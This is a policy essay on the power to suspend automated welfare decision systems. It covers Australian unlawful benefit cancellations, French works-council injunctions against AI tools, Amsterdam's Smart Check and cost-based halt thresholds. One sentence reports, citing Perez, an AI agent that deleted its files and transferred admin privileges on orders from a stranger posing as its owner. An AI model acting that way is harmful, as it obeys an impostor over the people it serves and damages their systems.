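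Wong and Mitchell explain in *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* that the law used to oblige officials to cancel or reduce payments when job seekers persistently failed to meet their obligations. In 2022 parliament gave officials discretion. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* traces the fault to software that nobody had updated to reflect the change. The system kept cancelling payments without a person first considering whether to do so, and 964 people lost their benefits this way between April 2022 and July 2024.

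Frontline staff had little chance of noticing this fault. The system had skipped the human decision, so no reviewer had to look at a cancellation before it took effect. The fault also affected an average of only about 36 people a month across the whole country, so a staff member who later spoke to one of them would have had little reason to suspect that there were hundreds.

DEWR's Secretary, its most senior official, decided to pause parts of the framework on advice from reviews then under way, according to the Department of Social Services' *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*. DEWR describes two reviews, one of whether the software followed the policy and another of whether decisions complied with the law. The first pause, on 4 July 2024, covered cancellations for persistent failures.

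It is unclear who first noticed the fault. On 27 November 2024, "officer-level staff" from DEWR, who rank below senior officials, briefed the Ombudsman's office on the possibly unlawful cancellations, according to a note in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. This was nearly five months after the first pause, so the briefing cannot have caused it, and these officers may not have handled individual cases. But they gave the Ombudsman the sort of information that officials had withheld in the Robodebt investigation seven years before.

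The halt was partial and had a safe default, because job seekers kept their payments while the department worked out whether it could lawfully cancel them. The rest of the framework kept operating. But after the Secretary decided in September 2024 to pause a second type of cancellation, the system cut off another 45 people, so someone evidently has to check that an order to stop has taken full effect.

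In March 2025 the department halted several more penalties because of failures that affected over 10,000 people, according to the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a campaign group that wanted the government to scrap the whole framework. A larger investigation had found more than ten times as many affected people as the department had previously known about. An initial halt can therefore help uncover related faults, as well as block decisions, if the department uses the time to look for them.

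The restart condition is stricter than any in the Robodebt scheme. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* says the department will not resume reductions or cancellations "unless and until it can be clearly demonstrated" that the process behind them complies with the law. DEWR reports that it has restarted some other parts of the framework, set up a unit to monitor them and required its staff to take training in decision-making. The paused provisions are due to return in stages from late 2026 into early 2027, according to the trade publication People Matters.

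Many of the people closest to the cases work for neither agency, because DEWR also delegates decisions to employment service providers, the organisations that job seekers report to. In *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Ombudsman recommended that DEWR monitor trends in these providers' decisions and respond to inconsistent ones. A provider's employee who notices a recurring fault would have to report it outside her own organisation before it reached a department that could order a pause.

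### A works council goes to court

Staff had more influence in a French case, but it did not concern an error. On 14 February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's introduction of several AI tools because the company had not properly consulted its works council, the elected staff body required in all but the smallest French companies. The council had repeatedly asked for a consultation without success, according to Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French employment law journal. The council then asked the court to order one and suspend the tools.

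French employers must consult the works council before they introduce new technology. The company eventually opened a consultation, but it had already started using some of the tools. According to *Intelligence artificielle*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the court treated this as a first implementation and not merely an experiment, because employees had been working with the tools for several months. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, calls the ruling the first in France on a company's introduction of AI.

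The works council only had to show that the employer had skipped a step, not that the tool had made a single mistake. This is much easier than showing that an error rate is unacceptable, and it let people with no control over the software obtain a halt that bound their employer. The company could restart the tool once it completed the consultation.

The same features limit what the ruling can do about systematic error. An employer has to consult the council but does not need its agreement, so it can introduce a bad tool once the procedure is over. Another article on Mondaq estimates the delay at one or two months if the council brings in an expert. If an employer consults properly and the system goes wrong a year later, the council cannot use this argument to stop it. The expert might find a fault before the tool is introduced, but only if the fault already exists.

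Other councils soon followed. In July 2025 a court in Créteil ordered a press group to suspend its generative AI tools. The journalists' union SNJ reports what appears to be the same case, in which the publisher Infopro Digital faced a penalty of €1,000 for each day it failed to disable the tools. When the central works council of CS Group France sued over two new programs in November 2025, the company suspended their introduction before the court ruled, according to the decision published by the union confederation CFDT (2026).

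CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* observes that French judges have tended to side with the councils on the duty to consult. In February 2026, however, a Paris court ruled that an employer did not need to consult its council about Microsoft's Copilot 365 assistant because the project was not important enough (CMS, *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important*). A benefits agency's new eligibility system would probably change its caseworkers' jobs more than an office assistant does, which would strengthen their council's case. A small change to one rule in an existing system would give the council a much weaker case, even if the change caused thousands of errors.

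### Amsterdam ends a pilot

Amsterdam stopped its welfare algorithm, Smart Check, at an easy point, when a trial had finished and the city had to decide whether to continue. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each application for social assistance to label it as worth investigating or not. The city tried it on real applications from April to July 2023. An employee of the department that enforces benefit rules checked the label, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

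Amsterdam scrapped its fraud-detection model, Smart Check, after concluding that it was neither fair nor effective. The city had set out to avoid another childcare benefits scandal. According to a report by the newspaper Trouw, carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, it was trying to build a fair model and keep vulnerable people out of trouble, more than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. The city revised the model when testing revealed bias, but scrapped it after some biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot, according to the Fund's summary of a joint investigation by Trouw, MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports.

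The employees who checked the labels were frontline reviewers, and their checks gave the city a second opinion on the algorithm's output during the trial. It is unclear how much weight the city gave those checks, or whether any of the employees had asked for the trial to be stopped. They may have supplied much of the evidence without taking a position on what the city should do.

When a pilot has an end date, officials have to justify continuing it; usually, someone has to justify stopping a system. Amsterdam had announced that it would decide after the Smart Check pilot whether the new method was better for residents, whereas the childcare benefit rules and Horizon continued until somebody produced a strong enough reason to stop them. Amsterdam's officials could end Smart Check after a few months without admitting that they had harmed thousands of people.

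A fixed point at which someone has to look at the evidence and make a fresh decision seems to matter more than the label "pilot". Oregon's child-welfare screening had been a pilot for four years when the state stopped it. The German state of Baden-Württemberg also spent about four years on its trial of a predictive policing program, but it had commissioned an independent review, and Redden and colleagues consider its decision to stop a good example.

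### Do staff stop systems without anyone recording it?

People inside an organization do sometimes stop its automated decision systems, and the known examples became public in unusual ways. Tenille Collins's temporary shutdown of automatic Robodebt debts became widely known because a Royal Commission could compel officials to give evidence. The stop involving the Michigan nurses is on record because the chair of the committee that listened to them also co-wrote the research. Otherwise, both stops would probably have stayed internal.

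Some stops are more likely to go unrecorded than others. A lawsuit creates public documents, and a regulator usually announces its orders, but a manager who disables a rule after a complaint may leave only an entry in a change log. Courts and regulators therefore very likely account for a smaller share of all stops than of the 241 in Perez's table, and private decisions for a larger share. Johnson and colleagues also suspect that organisations had undisclosed reasons for abandoning algorithms.

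A halt is also easier to miss in a small system. Staff could switch off one hospital reminder or one type of letter without the outside world noticing. A lasting halt to Robodebt or Horizon could hardly have gone unnoticed, because it would have shown up in budgets and forced senior managers to respond. For large systems, the lack of known cases in which staff ordered a halt is therefore reasonably good evidence that they lacked the power to do so, but it is almost no evidence for small rules inside a larger system.

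The published cases are a much poorer guide to who prompts a halt than to who orders one. An announcement names the Secretary, the judge or the committee because their decision binds the organisation, but it need not mention the clerk who noticed the fault. Formal power over large systems appears to lie with agency heads, company managers, regulators and courts. None of the three studies was designed to count how often they act because a frontline reviewer spoke up.

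## How should the power to suspend be divided, and how much evidence should it need?

A frontline reviewer should be able to hold the most harmful outputs for a few hours on weak evidence. Longer or wider suspensions should need stronger evidence and a decision by someone more senior. The amount of evidence needed depends mainly on how much harm a faulty system does while it runs and how much harm results from halting a sound one.

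### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the system is faulty. Let H be the harm avoided by halting a faulty system now rather than after an investigation, and C the cost of halting a sound one for the same time. On average, a halt saves pH and costs (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when the saving is larger, which means when

p > C / (C + H)

If C is €10,000 and H is €240,000, the threshold is 10,000/250,000, or 4%.

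American judges know a version of this rule. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a distributor sued a supplier that had dropped it and won an order keeping the contract in force until trial. On appeal, Posner (1986) compared the harm of wrongly refusing such an order with the harm of wrongly granting it, multiplying each harm by the probability of that error.

An invented benefits office, with forty reviewers and 1,000 cases a day, is an example of how one might arrive at such figures. Suppose investigating a suspected fault takes ten working days, and each wrong decision the reviewers miss does €1,000 of harm.

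| Output | Cases in ten days | Wrong decisions that slip through if the system is faulty | Harm | Cost of halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit cuts and debt notices | 1,500 | 200 | €200,000 | €2,000, because the office recovers money later |
| Decisions on new claims | 500 | 50 | €50,000 | €8,000, because staff need an extra half hour for each claim |
| Renewals | 8,000 | None | None | Almost nothing, if the office repeats the last payment |

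A full halt costs €10,000 whether or not the system is faulty, and it prevents €250,000 of harm if the system is faulty. The expected benefit of a halt therefore exceeds its cost when the probability of a fault is above 4%, which is the cost of the halt divided by the harm the fault would do.

A 4% threshold means accepting many false alarms. If the office halts the system 25 times, each time with exactly a 4% chance of a fault, about 24 of those halts will be unnecessary. The 24 unnecessary halts cost €240,000, and the one justified halt saves the same amount. Managers who see 24 unnecessary halts for every useful one will probably decide the rule is too sensitive, as many pilots have decided about the limits for a stable approach.

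Partial suspension costs less than halting the whole system. Holding only the cuts and debt notices costs €2,000 and prevents up to €200,000 of harm, so it is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. Also halting decisions on new claims costs another €8,000 and prevents another €50,000 of harm, so it is worthwhile only above 16%. If the office can halt part of the system, the 4% threshold no longer applies. The office should leave the system running below 1%, hold the cuts and notices between 1% and 16%, and halt everything above 16%.

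Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has made a change of this kind. It used to automatically stop payments to people whom its fraud-detection software flagged as suspicious. According to the magazine Big Issue, an official told a committee of MPs that the department had dropped this policy after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. The software apparently stayed in use without automatically stopping payments.

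A partial halt is possible only if the system can separate the affected cases from the rest. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality and had to withdraw both models from everyone. A benefits office that could not separate debt notices from payments would likewise have to halt both or neither.

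Mistakes do less harm when the office can easily reverse its decisions. If it could correct every mistake within days, so that each did €100 of harm instead of €1,000, the threshold for a full halt would rise from 4% to 40%. But this requires somebody to find the mistakes and correct them quickly. Robodebt's debts were reversible in principle, but many people waited years for their refunds.

A halt can also cost so much that no evidence of a fault would justify it. If the halt also stopped the 8,000 renewal payments, and each missed payment did €50 of harm, the cost would rise by €400,000, which is more than the harm the fault itself could do. Deciding what happens to payments during a halt can therefore matter more than refining the test for a fault.

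The calculation also suggests that a manager responsible for the system's output should not decide alone. Suppose she bears the full €10,000 cost of a halt, through missed targets and overtime, but only a twentieth of the harm to claimants, or €12,500, through complaints and lawsuits. Her own threshold is 10,000/12,500, so even if she is honest, she would wait until she was 80% sure. An official with no responsibility for the system's savings or output is better placed to decide on a longer suspension.

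Some lawyers reject such arithmetic altogether. The law review article *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls Posner's quantification "an abomination in theory and practice" and objects to bringing economic methods from markets into court procedure. The objection has some force here because nobody can put a reliable price on losing a home over a false debt. But rough figures are often good enough. If each wrong decision did between €500 and €5,000 of harm, the threshold for a full halt would be between 8% and 0.8%, so an office that was 30% sure of a fault should halt either way. A more serious problem is that the formula could favour running an unlawful system because halting it is expensive. The cost of halting does not justify running a system that officials know breaks the law.

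### Five ways to divide the power

An organisation can let staff act on a suspected fault in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | Failure it prevents | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| A report with no deadline | Needless halts | Managers never answer |
| A report that halts the system if nobody answers in time | Silence | Managers give empty answers |
| A stop by several reviewers together | One person's mistake or grudge | Reviewers wait for each other |
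| A short stop by one reviewer, which a senior official reviews within hours | Harm while a report waits | Frequent needless stops |
| An automatic stop when overrides pass a set rate | Hesitation and fear | Managers discourage overrides |

To compare them, it helps to know how strong one reviewer's evidence is. In the earlier example of a sequential test, justified overrides rise from 2% to 6% of cases when the system is faulty, so each justified override triples the odds of a fault, and each case without one lowers them by about 4%. Suppose the initial chance of a fault is one in 200. If a reviewer then justifiably overrides three of her 25 cases in a day, the chance rises to about 5%. That is enough to hold the cuts and debt notices, but well short of the 16% needed for the new claims.

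If a report has a 5% chance of being right, each day the office leaves it unanswered costs €1,000 on average, because faulty cuts and notices do €20,000 of harm a day. Holding the cuts and notices costs €200 a day. A report with no deadline suits a fault that does little damage or that the office can fully correct later. The faults in Robodebt and Horizon did serious damage that later correction could not fully undo, and reports were the main recourse staff and subpostmasters had.

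A deadline puts the burden on the person who wants to keep the system running. It should depend on how often the system does harm, so an office that sends debt notices every Friday should have to answer before Friday. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platforms two weeks to answer a worker's complaint, but missing that deadline doesn't halt anything. Halting the system by default when no reply arrives in time would have made warnings harder to ignore, but it would not have prevented a false assurance, such as the one the Ombudsman received about Robodebt. The reply should therefore state which cases the manager checked and what she found, and the reviewer should be able to send a poor reply to someone outside the manager's chain of command.

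Requiring several reviewers to agree greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose a reviewer calls for a stop whenever she makes at least three justified overrides in a day. Even if the system is sound, at least one of the forty reviewers will call for a stop on 41% of days by chance. If a stop requires three reviewers on the same day, a sound system stops on only 1.6% of days, about once every three months. If the system is faulty, three or more reviewers will call for a stop on almost 99% of days.

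A rule that lets several reviewers together stop the system works only if they reach their conclusions separately. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) distinguishes two forms of the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks a decision. One person can review the other's conclusion, or both can judge the case without knowing what the other thinks. The rule needs the second form, because three people repeating one colleague's suspicion provide little more evidence than the colleague alone. The rule also fails when a fault affects only a few desks. For example, if two specialists handle all self-employed claimants, three reviewers will never see a fault that affects only those claimants.

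A short stop by one reviewer covers those cases. In the invented office, a half-day hold on cuts and notices costs €100. Needless stops on 41% of days would cost about €10,000 over a working year, as much as half a day of faulty cuts and notices. The larger problem is that whoever investigates the stops, which average two a week and are nearly all needless, may soon lift them without looking. Reviewers can reduce the number of stops by stopping the system only when their overrides seem to have the same cause, which the simple count ignores.

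The stop should automatically notify the official on call and expire after a few hours unless she extends it. That would make it more like Toyota's cord, which summons a team leader, than Tenille Collins's switch-off, which her superior didn't know about. The official on call needs a deputy and a tested telephone number, like the one trading firms' compliance staff have for the people who control the kill function. The office must also verify who is ordering the stop. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's.

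If a high override rate suspends a system automatically, nobody needs the courage to order the suspension, but managers have another reason to discourage overrides. Poland's employment service, which had no such automatic stop, used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Its advisers could override the result, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

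Reviewers could misuse an automatic stop too, by overriding sound decisions until they triggered it. The office should therefore have somebody outside the team recheck a random sample of cases, including those that nobody overrode. But sampling finds errors only after the decisions have gone out, and it can miss a fault that affects a small group. In airport security, software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells the screeners whether they caught them. A benefits office could similarly plant decisions with known errors among its reviewers' cases. If the reviewers caught few of them, the office would have reason not to trust a low override rate.

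An office can combine these arrangements. It could let any reviewer hold cuts and debt notices for half a day, let three reviewers extend the hold until an official outside the team has answered them, and use the automatic stop as a backup. Only that official or the head of the agency could suspend decisions on new claims. Weak evidence can justify the reviewers' hold because it is narrow and causes little disruption. Suspending decisions on new claims is more disruptive, so that power would stay with people who can see the whole office's data.

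### A halt in the benefits office

Suppose a software update on a Thursday makes the system count some late-reported wages twice. The following Monday, a reviewer overrides three decisions for this reason, and on Tuesday morning she places a hold. The system keeps calculating but stores benefit cuts and debt notices instead of sending them, so they can still go out if she is wrong.

The official on call looks at overrides across the whole office. In the next hour, reviewers handle 125 cases and make seven justified overrides, which raises the probability of a fault from about 5% to 46%. This is well above 16%, so she also suspends the software's decisions on new claims and assigns those claims to staff. The suspension is now full, with defined exceptions, and its steps have to happen in the right order. Perez notes that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the release the shutdown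 was meant to prevent, so operators follow a sequence. Here, an abrupt shutdown could cause a missed payday, so the office must secure the file of regular payments before it switches off the calculation that normally produces it.

Existing claimants continue to receive the last amount calculated before the update. Some will get too much, and the office should decide beforehand whether it will ask for that money back. If so, it should tell people when it pays them, or the safe state will also leave them with unexpected debts. New claimants have no previous payment to repeat, so staff should decide their claims, starting with people who have no other income, and pay a provisional amount to anyone whose claim they cannot decide within a few days.

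The office has enough staff for this only because the halt is selective. Reviewers normally take about 19 minutes per case, so holding 150 cuts and notices a day frees about 48 hours of their combined time. The fifty new claims need an extra 25 hours, which leaves 23 hours, enough to recheck about 70 past decisions a day. After ten days, however, 1,500 held decisions are waiting, and reviewing them will take about 12 hours of each reviewer's time. The office should recalculate these decisions before anyone reviews them, because releasing them unchanged would only delay the errors.

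If instead the software stopped producing usable output for all 1,000 daily cases, and each took 49 minutes by hand, forty reviewers would finish fewer than 400 a day. The queue would grow by about 6,000 cases in ten days. An office that plans to fall back on manual work should measure this capacity in advance and keep the forms and training up to date. Havinga and colleagues recommend alternatives that work crews can arrange themselves, so a reviewer should be able to send a suspicious claim to the manual team without first persuading a manager.

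Suspending the system does not help people who received a wrong decision between Thursday and Tuesday. The office knows when the update took effect, so it can list every cut and debt notice since then. It should pause the deadlines for repaying and appealing, recall debts from any outside collector, and recalculate the cases without waiting for people to complain. Someone should also check the next morning that no notices went out overnight, because an Australian department cut off 45 more people after its head had ordered a pause.

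Restarting the software requires evidence that the fault is gone, and the thresholds are the same as for halting. New claims can return to it first, once the probability of a remaining fault is below 16%, but cuts and debt notices should wait until that probability is below 1%. The programmers should identify the cause and explain why the repair removes it. A tester who did not write the repair should then run the corrected software on past cases with known answers, particularly those with late-reported wages. If it makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen cases with late-reported wages, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below 1%.

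The official who ordered the suspension should approve the restart, with written agreement from the tester and the office's lawyer. The manager responsible for the office's savings should supply information but have no vote. The reviewer who placed the hold should see the results and be able to record an objection. After the restart, staff should check every cut and notice for the first week or two. If nobody has found the cause by the tenth day, the suspension should continue until the head of the agency either extends it or gives written reasons for lifting it, so that the office can't get the system restarted just by delaying the investigation.

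### Objections to giving frontline staff this power

Reviewers see too few cases to judge a whole system, and people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they have reason to doubt it. These are mainly reasons not to let a reviewer order a long suspension. A half-day hold requires only enough suspicion to justify looking at the pooled records. Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* argues that research on welfare caseworkers has concentrated on such mental limits and neglected the conditions in which caseworkers supervise the software. Poland's advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the software. An employer can change these conditions, so the advisers' poor record is not a reliable guide to what reviewers could do in better ones.

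False stops can also hurt people who are waiting for decisions, such as a claimant with no income who can't pay her rent while the office checks its software. This is a good reason to exclude new claims from the single reviewer's power and to hold only decisions that take something away. The same approach could work for an insurer, which could let approvals through and hold refusals, provided that patients continued to receive treatment in the meantime. It works less well for credit, because holding a refusal spares the applicant a wrong answer but doesn't provide the loan.

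Manual work may be worse than the software. In the example, the fault wrongly refuses 50 of 500 new claims. Suppose staff working by hand wrongly refuse 20 claims that sound software would have accepted. Switching to manual work then prevents only €30,000 of harm if the system is faulty, and does €20,000 of new harm if it is sound. Including the cost of extra staff time, the probability of a fault needed to justify the switch rises from 16% to 56%. The official in the invented office, who was 46% sure there was a fault, should then have left new claims with the software until she had more evidence.

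Human decisions aren't automatically fairer either. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from AI. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness. An office therefore needs to know its manual error rate before it treats manual work as a safe state. This objection doesn't apply to debt notices, because the office can hold them without anyone deciding them by hand.

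The democratic objection is that unelected staff could block a lawful policy. A reviewer who thinks a benefit cut is cruel might call it a software error, and forty reviewers placing holds in turn could keep a programme suspended for weeks. The rules should therefore allow a hold only when an output seems to conflict with the law, the agency's published rules or the facts of the case. They should bar staff from renewing a hold on grounds an official has already rejected. A minister should be able to lift a suspension with a signed and published explanation, unless a court has ordered it.

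These limits are hard to apply when someone objects to the method itself, as Colleen Taylor did with Robodebt. Her superiors called the method government policy, but it turned out to be unlawful. A short hold could not have settled whether the method was lawful, and a compliance officer shouldn't have the last word on what the law means. But a hold could have forced someone to defend the method in writing before the next debts went out. A reviewer who holds the output can also be protecting policy, because software can depart from what elected representatives decided. Australia's system, for example, kept cancelling payments automatically after parliament had given officials discretion.

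A power to stop may also harm the person who holds it. Havinga and colleagues observe that stop-work policies often create a duty to stop, which employers can use to hold workers responsible after an accident. An agency could similarly blame a reviewer for a fault that she had the power to halt but didn't notice. Legal scholars call such a person a "liability sponge" because she absorbs the blame without real control. The rules should protect reviewers who make a mistaken stop in good faith, and should make clear that failing to use the power does not make a reviewer responsible for the system's design.

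### Should agencies have to justify the system first?

Ben Green, a computer scientist and policy scholar, goes further and doubts that individual overseers should be the main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that oversight policies let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. He examined 41 policies and concluded, as Perez summarises it, that they legitimise algorithms by requiring a human check that people cannot perform. Overriding single outputs cannot repair a badly designed system, and when something goes wrong, the staff who were supposed to catch it get the blame.

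Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that empirical evidence supports any planned human oversight. It would then have to submit this justification to democratic review by the public, and could adopt the algorithm only after approval. Green would still allow human oversight, but agencies could no longer assume that it works.

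Public review would have been a much better safeguard against Robodebt than a stop button. Reviewers who saw the department's own 2014 analysis of averaging could hardly have approved the method. But they would have depended on honest information, which not even Cabinet received. A requirement to publish the formula would have helped more than a requirement to describe the scheme.

Approving a system before it is used cannot catch a fault that appears later. The thyroid reminders in Boston worked at first, and a review of Allegheny County's model could have missed the faulty database queries. Green's proposal and a power to suspend therefore deal with different problems, and an agency needs both. His demand for evidence also applies to the power to suspend, so before relying on it, an agency should test whether its reviewers notice planted faults and then stop the system.

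More recent proposals combine approval with continuing control. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report for two American advocacy groups, says that agencies should first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate and avoid it if not. If they do use one, the overseer needs actual power to monitor, change, suspend or end its use. The report also recommends that people who receive benefits have a say in these decisions and that agencies reconsider the system at regular points. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban admit there is little research on which forms of oversight work in benefits offices, so they draw largely on experience and expert judgment.

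The EDPS likewise supports public evaluation and approval before use, and says that authorities should ban systems that violate fundamental rights instead of relying on staff to correct them. It also describes "institutionalised distrust", a proposal by the scholar Johann Laux that assumes overseers may be mistaken or biased. Laux would have several people share decisions and limit how long anyone serves as an overseer. In the invented office, the official who decides on suspensions might serve for only three years, so that she does not come to regard the system's reputation as her own. The EDPS cautions that such arrangements may fail if the organisation's norms are biased.

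Perez (2026) proposes that the law require the capacity to stop a system to be maintained, and give supervising authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence. He also proposes backup channels for halting a system, and measures to contain and repair harm when a halt comes too late. His proposal mainly concerns AI agents that act on their own, but these measures would suit a benefits office at least as well, because its software is unlikely to interfere with a shutdown.

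An approval process could require such an office to submit its plan for a halt along with the software. In the plan, the office would name who can hold each type of output, estimate the harm from halting and from continuing, describe what claimants would receive during a halt, and state how many cases staff can decide by hand. The office would then have to rehearse the plan at least once a year, with real staff and a test copy of the payment file.
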